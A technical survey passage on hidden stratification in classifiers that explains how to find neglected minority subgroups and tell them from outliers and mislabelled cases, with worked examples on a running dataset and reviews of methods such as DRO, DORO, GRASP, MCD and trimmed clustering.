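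The formula for a case's pull helps explain why spurious correlates do harm. Suppose that a training set has 100 collapsed lungs, 80 of them with drains. At the start, with p at 0.5, the 80 have a total pull of 40. If the network learns to recognise drains and p rises to 0.99 for these cases, their total pull falls to 0.8. The network must then learn what a collapsed lung itself looks like almost entirely from the other 20. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyses this effect and proves, for a simplified network with two features, that strengthening one feature can reduce what the network learns about the other. In a small experiment, a slight shift in the data let a network separate two classes by horizontal position alone, and it then ignored vertical position. Longer training and several standard remedies made no difference.

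A model can avoid this failure. Seah, Tang and colleagues, including Oakden-Rayner, tested a commercial chest X-ray model on 2,557 studies in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021). Its AUC was 0.981 for simple collapsed lungs and 0.997 for the more dangerous tension type, and its performance was statistically non-inferior in every subgroup examined, including those defined by chest drains. An independent repeat would be valuable, because the paper counted only AUC differences above 0.05 as clinically significant and the model's maker publishes it as evidence for its products. The result still shows that a gap found in one model need not appear in every model for the same task.

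### Three ways to look for the failure

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three procedures for finding subclasses on which a classifier performs poorly. Each needs only the test data, so nobody has to relabel a large training set.

One way to check, called schema completion, is to list the important subclasses in advance and label them in the test set. This gives an error rate for each subclass, and a professional body could set a standard list so that different models can be compared. It can't reveal a subclass that nobody thought to include, and new treatments or diseases can make the list out of date. Measuring the error rate precisely on a rare subclass also requires a large test set. With 38 subtle fractures, a sensitivity of 0.900 has a standard error of about five percentage points.

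In error auditing, a person reads through the model's mistakes and looks for patterns. A radiologist who looked through the false positives and false negatives of the collapsed-lung model noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. A list of subgroups written in advance would have included "collapsed lung without a drain" only if someone had already suspected the problem. The method works only if there are enough examples to form a pattern and the auditor recognises it. With the error rates used earlier for the running dataset (2 per cent on the majority and 50 per cent on the minority subgroup), an auditor who reads ten errors at random will see about seven from the minority subgroup. If that subgroup had 10 members instead of 80, the auditor would see about two, which might look like coincidence.

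The third procedure is to have an algorithm propose the groups. The researchers took all the test images with a given label and ran k-means on the network's internal features, with k from 2 to 5. For each k, they chose the two clusters of more than 100 images that differed most in error rate. From these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were farthest apart. For collapsed lungs, drains appeared in 17 per cent of the high-error cluster and 84 per cent of the low-error cluster, so the method recovered most of what the radiologist had found. It failed on MURA, where hardware made up 29 per cent of one cluster and 26 per cent of the other, and degenerative disease 12 and 8 per cent. Clustering can separate only groups that differ in the features it receives, and a network that can't recognise degenerative disease may have no feature for it.

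K-means can help reveal a subgroup's high error rate even when it doesn't isolate the subgroup. In the running dataset with k = 2, it puts the minority subgroup in a cluster with about 172 members of the majority. At the error rates above, that cluster has an error rate of 17 per cent, against 2 per cent in the other. With k = 3, the minority's cluster has 104 members and an error rate of 39 per cent. Either error rate would give an analyst a reason to examine the cluster. The minimum cluster size could hide the subgroup, though, because a cluster containing only its 80 members would fall below it. More elaborate slice discovery algorithms use the classifier's errors to form the groups.

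### Groups with only one example

Each member of the minority subgroup in the running dataset has 79 others like it. Real collections also contain kinds of case so rare that the training set has only one example. Feldman argues that a model must memorise such examples to be as accurate as possible, even though some of them are useless. His measure of memorisation for a training example is:

memorisation = P(correct on the example | trained with it) − P(correct on the example | trained without it)

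If a network labels a picture correctly 95 per cent of the time when the picture is in its training set and 10 per cent of the time when it isn't, the value is 0.85. The value is near zero for a member of a large, consistent group, because the network can learn to predict its label from the other members.

In this argument, the data are a mixture of many groups with unknown shares, and the training set has n examples. A group with a share near 1/n will probably supply about one training example and about one in every n future cases, so learning its label is worthwhile. A group with a far smaller share may also supply one example by chance, but the model will almost never be given another. A lone example doesn't show which kind of group it came from. Suppose there are 100 groups with a share of 0.01/n for every group with a share of 1/n. The chance of appearing exactly once in the training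 set is about 0.37 for a group of the more common kind and 0.0099 for one of the rarer kind, so 27 per cent of lone examples come from groups worth learning. A model that ignores all lone examples to avoid learning from the other 73 per cent also fails to learn from these.

Feldman turns this into a lower bound. In the simplest version, where every label is correct, a model's expected error exceeds the best possible by at least τ₁ times the expected number of lone examples that it gets wrong:

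τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is a group's share, and τ₁ is the expected share of a group that has appeared exactly once. Feldman calculates τ₁ for a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common group has a share proportional to 1/i, with 50,000 groups and n = 50,000 training examples. In this case τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17 per cent of the examples are the only one from their group. With ten equally common labels, a model that guesses on these examples gets nine tenths of them wrong, which adds 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, to its error.

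The conclusion depends on most lone examples being labelled correctly. Feldman notes that a wrong label in a well-represented group is different, because the other members show what the label should be and memorising the wrong one can do harm. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says that memorisation may reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets.

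Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by training thousands of networks on random 70 per cent samples of the data and comparing those trained with each image to those trained without it. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, about 32 per cent of training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for the same number of random images. On CIFAR-100, the researchers found 888 test images on which a particular memorised training image had a strong effect. Removing those training images lowered accuracy on the 888 from 72.1 to 45.4 per cent. That drop accounts for nearly all of the 2.5-point fall over the whole test set, so the removed images had helped almost exclusively with the test images that resembled them.

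Some of this effect comes from how people collected the pictures. The pairs with the strongest effects were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are poor evidence about rare kinds of object. More than 80 per cent of the pairs had weaker effects, and most of those looked very similar but did not come from the same series.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) suppressed memorisation during training. On a version of ImageNet with very uneven class sizes, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while larger classes improved only sometimes. The theory predicts this pattern, but suppression strong enough to stop memorisation might also interfere with other learning from small samples. Classes of up to 80 images are also very different from Feldman's lone examples.

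Some evidence also comes from text. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) claims to be the first empirical test of the theory on language tasks. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes later work on text datasets whose results also agree with the theory. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, arguing that a model can combine rare features it has memorised to handle combinations it has never seen.

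If the theory is right, any method that limits memorisation will tend to reduce accuracy most for small groups. Feldman offers this as an explanation for why model compression and privacy-preserving training affect groups unevenly. An auditor should therefore repeat the subgroup tests after either step, even if overall accuracy has barely changed.

### Recent measurements

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to detect enlarged hearts and used an algorithm to divide 22,281 test X-rays into 15 groups. The network's accuracy was near 90 per cent on most groups but below 60 per cent on some. When they divided the same X-rays by recorded attributes, such as sex, age and other illnesses, no group had accuracy that low.

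On skin lesions, the same method found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant cases, about 1 per cent of the test set, on which the classifier was only 5 per cent accurate. At least 684 of the roughly 701 errors must have been false alarms, since only 17 cases were malignant. The algorithm formed its groups partly from the classifier's own predictions, which it weighted heavily, so this group may consist largely of lesions that the classifier had called malignant. Where cancer is rare, most members of any such group will be false alarms. However, the groups as a whole also differed in lesion colour and size, so they partly reflected visible features of the lesions.

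Bissoto and colleagues found that their groups matched patients' sex poorly in both datasets. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, found no significant link between race and missed abnormalities. The risk of a miss was higher for architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, even after adjusting for race, age and breast density. An audit by demographic group is still necessary for fairness, but it may not find the cases on which a model performs worst.

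Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, report low scores even for training methods meant to protect weak groups, such as those that give extra weight to high-loss cases. They compared five such methods on seven types of skin lesion, with groups defined by age, sex and the lesion's place on the body. The best method reached 39.1 per cent accuracy on its worst group and a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the seven types) of 71.9 per cent. These figures aren't directly comparable, because balanced accuracy gives rare lesion types as much weight as common ones and accuracy within a group does not. Adding the paper's own method raised the worst-group accuracy to 49.4 per cent.

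## Telling a minority subgroup from outliers

Outliers and members of a minority subgroup can both have high losses, but training should give more weight to a subgroup the model neglects and less weight or none to a mislabelled or corrupted case. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) proposed a training method that concentrates on high-loss cases. They left open whether an algorithm could be "both fair to unknown latent groups and robust" to outliers.

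Later work has only partly answered that question. The methods below work if outliers have even higher losses than the subgroup, if outliers don't resemble one another, or if someone supplies a small clean sample with group labels. Some such condition is necessary because, as Hashimoto and colleagues point out, an adversary can create high-loss cases that look like a minority group.

### Why the loss is ambiguous

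The running dataset has 1,000 points, including 20 outliers, most of which have wrong labels. If a classifier gives the recorded label a probability of 0.98 on the majority, 0.50 on the minority subgroup and 0.02 on the outliers, the losses are 0.02, 0.69 and 3.91. Removing the 100 points with the highest losses would remove every outlier and the whole minority subgroup. Weighting each point by its loss would give an outlier almost six times the weight of a subgroup member.

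Some robust training methods ignore high-loss cases, while others, such as Just Train Twice, give extra weight to cases that a first model got wrong. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) found that software that searches for wrong labels tends to confuse examples from small classes with mislabelled ones. Calibration, which adjusts a classifier's probabilities to match observed frequencies, reduced the confusion. Those small classes had their own labels, so an analyst could count their members, which isn't possible with a hidden subgroup.

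### Outlier scores and masking

An outlier score measures how unusual a case is without using a classifier's loss. The simplest is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. The 980 points have a mean of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 1.36, so the centre of the minority subgroup is only about 2.4 standard deviations from the mean. A common rule that flags points beyond three standard deviations would probably flag none of the subgroup's 80 points. If the mean and standard deviation are computed from the majority alone, the centre is 3.5 standard deviations away, and the rule would flag about 76 of the 80.

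Statisticians call this effect masking. The subgroup pulls the mean towards itself and widens the standard deviation, which makes its own members look less extreme. If a group has share b and moves ever further from the rest, its centre's distance from the overall mean approaches a limit:

maximum distance = √((1 − b)/b) standard deviations

The limit is 3.35 for the 80 points and 3 for any group with a tenth of the data. *Class Introspection* (Kage and Andreadis, 2021) raises a similar objection to the commonality score, which compares a network's response to a case with its average response to the class. Many unusual cases can skew that average.

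The median and the median distance from it are less sensitive to a small group than the mean and standard deviation. If we score points with them instead, scaling the median distance to match a standard deviation, the subgroup's centre scores about 3.0. A cut-off of 3 then flags about 45 of the subgroup's 80 points as outliers and leaves the other 35. This robust score measures only how far each point is from the median, so it can't show that the points form a group.

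Another score is the distance to a case's k-th nearest neighbour, which is large for an isolated case and small for a member of a tight group. A third score compares the density around a case with the density around its neighbours. Density here is one divided by the distance to the k-th neighbour, and the score is the neighbours' average density divided by the case's own, so an ordinary case scores about 1. The local outlier factor is a refinement of this score.

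| Score | Minority member at 3.5 | Majority member at −2.5 | Isolated point at 8.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviations from the mean | 2.4 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Distance to 10th neighbour | 0.05 | 0.30 | 4.7 |
| Distance to 100th neighbour | 1.5 | 1.3 | 6.5 |
| Relative local density, k = 10 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 30 |

With k = 10, the minority member gets a lower outlier score than a majority member in the tail on both neighbour-based measures, because its ten nearest neighbours all belong to its own group. With k = 100, some neighbours lie outside the group, and the minority member's distance score rises above the tail member's. Its relative density score is still only about 1.2, because most of its neighbours belong to the same group and lie in equally sparse regions.

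This masking is useful for removing outliers while keeping the subgroup. A neighbour distance with k well below 80 separates the isolated point from everything else. But the same setting would miss a clump of 11 identical errors, and the right k depends on the size of a group that hasn't been found yet. Distances also become less informative in data with many dimensions, where points are sparse. Kage and Andreadis give this as a reason not to use DBSCAN with ordinary distances on such data.

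### Training on the worst cases

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model for the worst reweighting of its data within a set limit, instead of for the data as they stand. Because a neglected group is one such reweighting, the model can protect it without knowing who belongs to it. Hashimoto and colleagues minimise

max over Q of E_Q[loss], subject to D(Q, P) ≤ r

Here P is the distribution of the data and Q is a reweighted version of it. If Q multiplies the weight of a case by v, the chi-square distance D is the average of (v − 1)² over the data. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that if D is limited to r = (1/α − 1)², the worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss of any group with share α. Lowering the worst-case loss therefore lowers the upper bound on the loss of every group of that size.

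Equivalently, training minimises the average of (loss − η)² over the cases whose loss exceeds a threshold η, and ignores the rest. The method can work well when most high-loss cases are genuine. Hashimoto and colleagues tested it on an autocomplete system for tweets in two dialects, using ratings from crowd workers and simulated changes in the user base. For users of the minority dialect, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85.

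Outliers can dominate this objective. For a group with a share of 0.08, r is 11.5², or about 132. Moving all the weight onto the 20 outliers in the running dataset multiplies their weight by 50 and gives a distance of 0.02 × 49² + 0.98 × 1 = 49, well within the limit. With the losses above, the worst reweighting therefore puts all the weight on the outliers and none on the minority subgroup. A milder version, conditional value at risk (CVaR), gives equal weight to the worst fraction α of cases. With α = 0.08, it would train on the 20 outliers and 60 members of the subgroup.

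*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem on COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending. Both versions of DRO were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. After the researchers removed the 1,000 hardest of the 5,049 training cases, DRO became accurate and stable. That result alone doesn't show that outliers caused the problem, because the removed fifth may have included many genuine hard cases. The researchers got more convincing evidence by flipping 20 per cent of the remaining labels at random, which made DRO perform much worse but barely affected ordinary training.

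Their correction, DORO, sorts each batch of training cases by loss, drops the fraction ε with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. In the running dataset, ε = 0.02 would drop exactly the 20 outliers, and CVaR would then concentrate on the 80 members of the subgroup. But DORO is least reliable when the model fails most severely on the subgroup. If the classifier gives the correct labels of the subgroup a probability of only 0.01, each member's loss rises to 4.61, above the outliers' 3.91, so DORO drops 20 members of the subgroup and keeps every outlier.

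Zhai and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, on CelebA and on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-square DRO | Chi-square with DORO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
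| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

DORO improved on DRO in every comparison, though often by less than the uncertainty in the figures. Training remained unstable. On CelebA, the worst group's accuracy varied between passes through the data with a standard deviation of 16.8 points under CVaR with DORO, compared with 21.5 under CVaR alone and 8.6 under ordinary training.

Zhai and colleagues say their work answers the open question positively, which is a broader claim than their evidence supports. They used group labels in the validation data to choose the best model, and they report that choosing well without such labels is very hard. CelebA's smallest group is about 0.8 per cent of the data, so setting ε = 0.01 could in principle discard the whole group.

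Their theoretical guarantee is also weak unless outliers are very rare. It limits the loss on the worst group to the larger of two quantities, one of which is

(3σ/α) √(ε/(1 − ε))

where σ² is an upper limit on the average squared loss over clean data. With α = 0.082 and ε = 0.02, this comes to 5.25σ. Yet the loss on a group with share α can never exceed σ/√α, which is 3.5σ here, whatever the training method. The guarantee says something new only if ε is below about α/9, or 0.9 per cent in this example.

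Knowing the groups doesn't remove the ambiguity either. Group DRO uses group labels and trains at each step on the group with the highest average loss. *Focus on the Common Good* (Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi, 2021) tested it on a clean majority group of 450 cases, a clean minority group of 100, and another group of 450 in which 20 per cent of the labels were flipped at random. Group DRO trained only on the noisy group. Even a perfect model has an average logarithmic loss of about 0.50 on labels with that much noise, so the group kept the highest loss however well the model fitted it.

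Piratla and colleagues instead favour the group whose training step most reduces the average loss over all groups. This lowered the test loss on the worst group from 0.35 to 0.25. The change helps because a model learns little from one group's random errors that is useful for the other groups, whereas a neglected group may share real features with them.

### Clustering by gradient

The loss on a case is a single number, so it can't show whether the model fits two cases badly in the same way. The gradient of the loss is more informative because it gives the direction in which a case would push each of the model's parameters. In *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022) expected members of a subgroup to push in similar directions and outliers to push in directions of their own, so their method, GRASP, clusters the gradients.

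Logistic regression shows how this works. For features x and a label y of 0 or 1, the model computes s = w·x + b and gives label 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The loss is

ℓ = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Since dp/ds = p(1 − p), the chain rule gives

dℓ/ds = −y(1 − p) + (1 − y)p = p − y

The derivative of s is x with respect to w and 1 with respect to b, so the full gradient is

(p − y) · (x, 1)

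A case's gradient is its feature vector, with a 1 appended, multiplied by the model's error. If the model is confident and right, the error is near 0, so the gradient shrinks towards the origin. If the model is confident and wrong, the error is near 1 or −1, so the gradient is almost the same as the original vector, possibly with its sign flipped.

As before, majority members above zero in the running dataset are labelled positive and everything else is labelled negative. With w = 2 and b = 0, the classifier's threshold is at zero. Among the cases labelled negative, majority members at −1 and −2 have gradients of (−0.12, 0.12) and (−0.04, 0.02). A minority member at 3.5 has a gradient of (3.50, 1.00), and the gradients of the other 79 minority members are close to it. A majority member at 1 that has been mislabelled as negative has a gradient of (0.88, 0.88), away from both groups.

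GRASP proceeds in five steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for every training case.
3. Within each label, measure the distances between gradients by the angle between them, after subtracting the average gradient for that label.
4. Run DBSCAN on those distances. Its clusters become the estimated groups, and GRASP discards the points that DBSCAN marks as noise.
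5. Train a new model on the remaining cases with group DRO, using the estimated groups.

Zeng and colleagues measured how well the clusters matched the true groups with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which counts pairs of cases. Let S be the number of pairs that share both a true group and a cluster, A the number that share a true group, B the number that share a cluster, and N the number of all pairs. Then

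ARI = (S − AB/N) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/N)

The term AB/N is the value of S expected by chance. An ARI of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means a match no better than chance. For k-means on the running dataset with k = 2, the ARI is 0.31, although purity is 91.8 per cent. With k = 3, the clustering nearly isolates the minority subgroup, but the ARI falls to 0.21 because the majority is split in two. A low ARI therefore doesn't prove that a clustering has failed to separate the minority subgroup.

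The tests below used Waterbirds and an artificial dataset of 1,000 points. To add outliers, the researchers flipped 5 per cent of the labels in the artificial dataset. In Waterbirds, they flipped 2 per cent of the labels and distorted another 3 per cent of the images. Each cell gives the ARI without outliers, then with them.

| Dataset and clusterer | Original features | Gradients |
| --- | --- | --- |
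| Artificial, k-means | 0.55, 0.36 | 0.84, 0.64 |
| Artificial, DBSCAN with ordinary distance | 0.59, 0.60 | 0.77, 0.72 |
| Artificial, DBSCAN with angles | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| Waterbirds, k-means | 0.39, 0.39 | 0.72, 0.72 |
| Waterbirds, DBSCAN with ordinary distance | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.73, 0.73 |
| Waterbirds, DBSCAN with angles | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.75, 0.75 |

Gradients gave better clusters in every row. The evidence that outliers do no harm is weaker. Five of the six Waterbirds pairs agree to four decimal places, which is surprising if the researchers recomputed them after altering 5 per cent of the images. On the artificial data, outliers did lower the score for k-means, which must put every point in a cluster.

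Better clusters didn't always produce a better classifier. On clean Waterbirds, GRASP raised accuracy on the worst group from 60.8 to 68.5 per cent. The clustering method of Sohoni and colleagues reached 75.2 per cent, although its ARI was only 0.28. On COMPAS, GRASP's gain over ordinary training was less than half a point. For both GRASP and the method of Sohoni and colleagues, the published accuracies on CivilComments are identical to those on Waterbirds with outliers, probably because of a copying error, so we can't tell from them which did better on CivilComments.

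*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) also suggests that imperfect detection can be enough when the data are fairly clean. Its procedure flagged 462 Waterbirds images without using group labels. Only 169 belonged to the two minority groups, but those were 70 per cent of the 240 images in these groups. Rebalancing the training data with these flags raised accuracy on the worst group from 57.3 to 80.8 per cent, compared with 85.8 per cent using the true group labels. The extra weight on the other 293 images, which were ordinary, evidently did little damage, but it could do much more if such images were mislabelled.

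GRASP can also wrongly identify mislabelled cases as a group. If annotators mislabelled 40 similar cases near 1 in the running dataset, the gradients of those cases would all lie near (0.88, 0.88) and could form a cluster.

### Using a small clean sample

A trusted sample can help distinguish minority cases from outliers when the loss and gradients cannot. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) weights training cases by their estimated effect on performance on a separate set of high-quality data. This method gave most correctly labeled minority cases more weight than majority cases, and gave nearly all mislabeled minority cases almost no weight.

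Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* that correcting labels using nearest neighbours works less well when errors are concentrated within a minority group. This is because the neighbours' labels can be mostly wrong too. If 60 per cent of the labels in the running dataset's minority subgroup were wrong, a majority vote among five random neighbours would give the wrong label 68 per cent of the time. The correction would make the labels worse, even though those errors would affect only about 5 per cent of the whole dataset.

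Jo and colleagues' own method builds a reference sample from validation cases with correct labels and known groups, giving minority groups a large share. It then calculates how much change it would take to turn the training data into that sample by moving weight between similar cases with the same label. Training cases that fit the reference sample well get more weight. A mislabelled case tends to get less, because it looks unlike the trusted cases with the same recorded label. They report better accuracy on the worst group than earlier methods, both with random errors and with errors concentrated in minority groups. However, someone must already have identified the minority groups in the validation data, so the method doesn't find unknown ones.

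### Disagreement between five scores

The division of image collections by Carlini and colleagues into prototypes, submodes and exceptions, described earlier, rests on five scores of how well represented an image is:

- Adversarial robustness is the size of the smallest change to the image that alters the model's answer.
- Holdout retraining measures how little the model's output changes after further training on a separate set of images.
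- Ensemble agreement measures how closely many models, of different sizes and trained on different subsets, agree about the image.
- Model confidence is the average confidence of such models in their own answers.
- Private training finds the strongest privacy protection under which models still classify the image correctly.

The first two measures correlated strongly with each other on the three smaller datasets, as did the next two, so the researchers combined each pair into a single score: a boundary score and an ensemble score. "Memorized exceptions" were images in the top quarter on the ensemble score but in the bottom half on both the boundary score and private training. The models were confident about these images, but slightly altering the image or the model could change the answer, as one would expect if the models had learned each image individually.

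An MNIST example counted as an "uncommon submode" if it ranked in the bottom quarter on private training and in the top half on the other measures. Private training adds noise and limits how much each example can influence the model. If the limit is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the combined influence of 80 similar examples can reach eight times the noise, while a lone example can reach only a tenth of it. If the noise rises to 100, a group of 900 still stands out but the group of 80 doesn't. The level of privacy protection at which the model fails on an example therefore roughly indicates how many similar examples support it.

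The approach needs no group labels, but it requires training many models, and the researchers chose the cut-offs by hand. They checked the resulting sets by clustering and looking at the images, not against known subgroups and errors, so they did not measure how often the rules confuse the two. The results do show that low scores alone are a poor reason to discard data, since only about 10 per cent of the 5,000 least typical images met the definition of memorized exceptions.

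### Signs that an analyst can check

The easiest first check is to look at a badly fitted case's nearest neighbours. If they have the same recorded label and the model gets them wrong too, the case probably belongs to a subgroup. If they have a different label and the model gets them right, a labelling error is more likely. A subgroup member should also be among its neighbours' own nearest neighbours. In the running dataset, the ten nearest neighbours of an isolated point at 8.5 all belong to the minority subgroup, but the point is not among the ten nearest neighbours of any of them. An analyst should count near-duplicates once, since ten copies of a corrupted photograph are not ten independent cases.

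Recurrence in fresh data is stronger evidence. Another 1,000 points from the same source should include about 78 between 2.9 and 4.1, give or take 9. Isolated errors are unlikely to recur in the same places. If 20 of them fell at random over a range 100 units wide, we would expect an average of only 0.24 within 0.6 of any given earlier outlier. The new data should come from a different instrument or annotator where possible, because a systematic fault in the original one would also recur.

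A genuine subgroup should also have a description that fits its members and few other cases, such as "ones with serifs" or "collapsed lungs without a drain". One way to test the description is to ask someone who hasn't seen the group to use it to pick out the members from a mixed set. "Cases that are difficult for the model" would fail, because it only restates how the search found them. Sometimes an accurate description shows that a coherent group consists of errors. If every member is a reading from one faulty scanner, the remedy is to repair the scanner and correct or remove the readings. Giving them more weight would make the model worse.

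## Fitting the majority first and examining what is left

Masking makes a minority subgroup hard to see, because the subgroup distorts the model used to look for it. One way round this is to fit a model to the majority alone, so that the subgroup appears among the cases the model fits badly. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fit a model by a method that a small group can't distort.
2. Score every case, including any that the fit left out, by how badly the model fits it.
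3. Collect the cases with scores above a cut-off. These are the residue.
4. Look for groups in the residue.
5. Add any group found to the model, refit, and repeat until the residue has no structure.

Methods that choose prototypes before criticisms work in the same order.

### Fits that resist a small group

The simplest robust fit uses the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the points from their median. Multiplying the MAD by 1.483 makes it match the standard deviation for normal data. The 980 points of the running dataset have a median of 0.11 and a MAD of 0.75, which gives a scale of 1.11. The centre of the minority subgroup, at 3.5, is therefore (3.5 − 0.11)/1.11, or about 3.0, scaled deviations from the median. A cut-off of 2.5 leaves about 78 of the subgroup's 80 members and about five members of the majority in the residue.

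The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) does the same job for several variables at once. From n cases, it selects the h whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which means the h cases packed into the smallest volume. Their mean μ and covariance Σ, with a correction for the tails that this selection cuts off, describe the majority. The score of any case x is its distance in standard deviations, allowing for correlations between the variables:

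d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Trying every set of h cases would take too long, so software uses an approximation called FastMCD, described in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017). It computes a mean and covariance from a few random cases, keeps the h cases closest to that fit, and recomputes the mean and covariance from those. Repeating the selection and refitting never increases the determinant. FastMCD does this twice from each of many random starts, then continues with only the ten that have the lowest determinants.

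With one variable, the chosen points are always consecutive in sorted order, so the calculation is exact. If h is 735, three quarters of the 980 points, the chosen points run from about −1.33 to 1.33. Their standard deviation is 0.68, which the correction raises to 1.12. A further step, called reweighting, refits using every point within 2.24 corrected standard deviations of the chosen points' mean.

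| Fit | Centre | Standard deviation | Distance to the centre of the 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.29 | 1.36 | 2.4 |
| Median and MAD | 0.11 | 1.11 | 3.0 |
| MCD | 0.00 | 1.12 | 3.1 |
| MCD after reweighting | 0.00 | 1.04 | 3.4 |
| Majority alone | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.5 |

The gain can be larger with more variables. Hubert and colleagues computed both kinds of distance for 59 Italian wines, using measurements of 13 chemical constituents. None of the wines stood out by ordinary distance, but seven clearly did by MCD distance.

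A smaller h lets the MCD tolerate more outliers but makes its estimates less precise. The MCD can withstand up to n − h outliers, according to *Real-time outlier detection for large datasets by RT-DetMCD* (2019), and here the minority subgroup counts among them. With two variables, h at half the data and no outliers, the estimated variances are only as precise as ordinary estimates from 6 per cent of the data. Reweighting raises this to 45.5 per cent. An analyst looking for groups of up to 20 per cent could reasonably start with h at three quarters of the data, which leaves some room for other outliers.

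### How much to trim

Trimmed k-means applies the same idea to clustering. The user chooses a fixed share of points to leave out. In each pass, the algorithm leaves out that share, choosing the points farthest from their nearest centre, then moves each centre to the mean of the remaining points assigned to it. With one centre and one variable, it keeps the same points as the MCD. The table shows the result for the 980 points with one centre.

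| Points trimmed | Minority members trimmed | Majority members trimmed | Minority members still in the fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 39 (4%) | 38 | 1 | 42 |
| 80 (8.2%) | 77 | 3 | 3 |
| 196 (20%) | 80 | 116 | 0 |

Trimming too little leaves the half of the subgroup nearest the majority in the fit, where it continues to distort the result. Trimming exactly the subgroup's share removes nearly all of it. Trimming too much removes the whole subgroup along with 116 majority members, who then make up most of the trimmed points. Trimming too much is the safer mistake, because an analyst can separate the subgroup from the majority's tails afterwards.

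Outliers use up part of the trimmed share. If the 20 isolated points are put back, trimming 80 of the 1,000 points removes those 20 first and then only about 60 members of the subgroup. The trimmed share should therefore be larger than the combined share of the subgroup and the outliers, although the size of neither is known in advance.

The number of centres matters too. It should equal the number of majorities, which is one here, and not the total number of groups. With two centres and 20 points trimmed, trimmed k-means would remove the isolated points and then split the remaining 980 near 0.87, as ordinary k-means does. *TCLUST*, a more flexible method, can fit both groups at once. García-Escudero, Hennig and colleagues (2023), in *Choice of trimming proportion and number of clusters in robust clustering*, define its aim as maximising

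Σ log(πⱼ φ(xᵢ; μⱼ, Σⱼ))

over the points that remain after trimming. Here πⱼ is the share of the cluster that contains point xᵢ, and φ is a normal density with the cluster's own mean and covariance. A limit c on how much the clusters' spreads may differ prevents a few points that happen to lie close together from forming a meaningless cluster. In one dimension, c limits the ratio of the variances. That ratio is 11 in the running dataset, so c must be at least 11 to allow the correct shapes. With no trimming, the correct division of the 980 points then scores −1,571 and the k-means division −1,771, so TCLUST prefers the correct one.

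The trimmed share and the number of clusters can't be chosen separately. García-Escudero and colleagues measure how much the score rises when one more cluster is allowed, and treat a small rise as a sign that the existing number is enough. In the running dataset, going from one cluster to two raises the score by 119 if nothing is trimmed, but by fewer than 30 if 80 points are trimmed. The data support two descriptions: two clusters with no trimming, where the 80 points form one of the clusters, or one cluster with those points, 8 per cent of the data, set aside as outliers. García-Escudero and colleagues compare the rises with those in simulated data and give the user a shortlist of reasonable solutions instead of choosing one automatically.

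### Adding cases one at a time

The forward search avoids fixing the trimmed share in advance. It starts with a small central set of cases, fits a mean and covariance, and measures the distance of every case from that fit. It then forms a new set from the closest cases, with one more case than before, and repeats until the set includes every case. At each size, the analyst records the distance of the nearest case still outside the set. A sudden rise in this distance means that no majority cases are left outside the set.

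The table compares this distance for the 980 points, measured in standard deviations of the current set, with the value expected for 980 points drawn from a single normal distribution.

| Cases in the set | Running dataset | Single normal group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 800 | 2.06 | 1.95 |
| 900 | 2.96 | 2.13 |
| 940 | 2.85 | 2.30 |
| 970 | 2.75 | 2.67 |

The difference is greatest at about 900, the size of the majority. It then shrinks because the minority members entering the set increase the standard deviation, which masks those still outside. An analyst who looked only at the end of the search would see almost nothing unusual. The search can also start inside the wrong group, so it is worth running from several starting sets.

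### What the residue contains

Fitting the majority can leave a residue even when the data contain no minority subgroup. The cut-off of 2.24 used with the MCD flags 2.5 per cent of normally distributed data, so a million cases with no subgroup would still leave a residue of about 25,000. Hubert and colleagues warn that the cut-off often flags more cases than it should.

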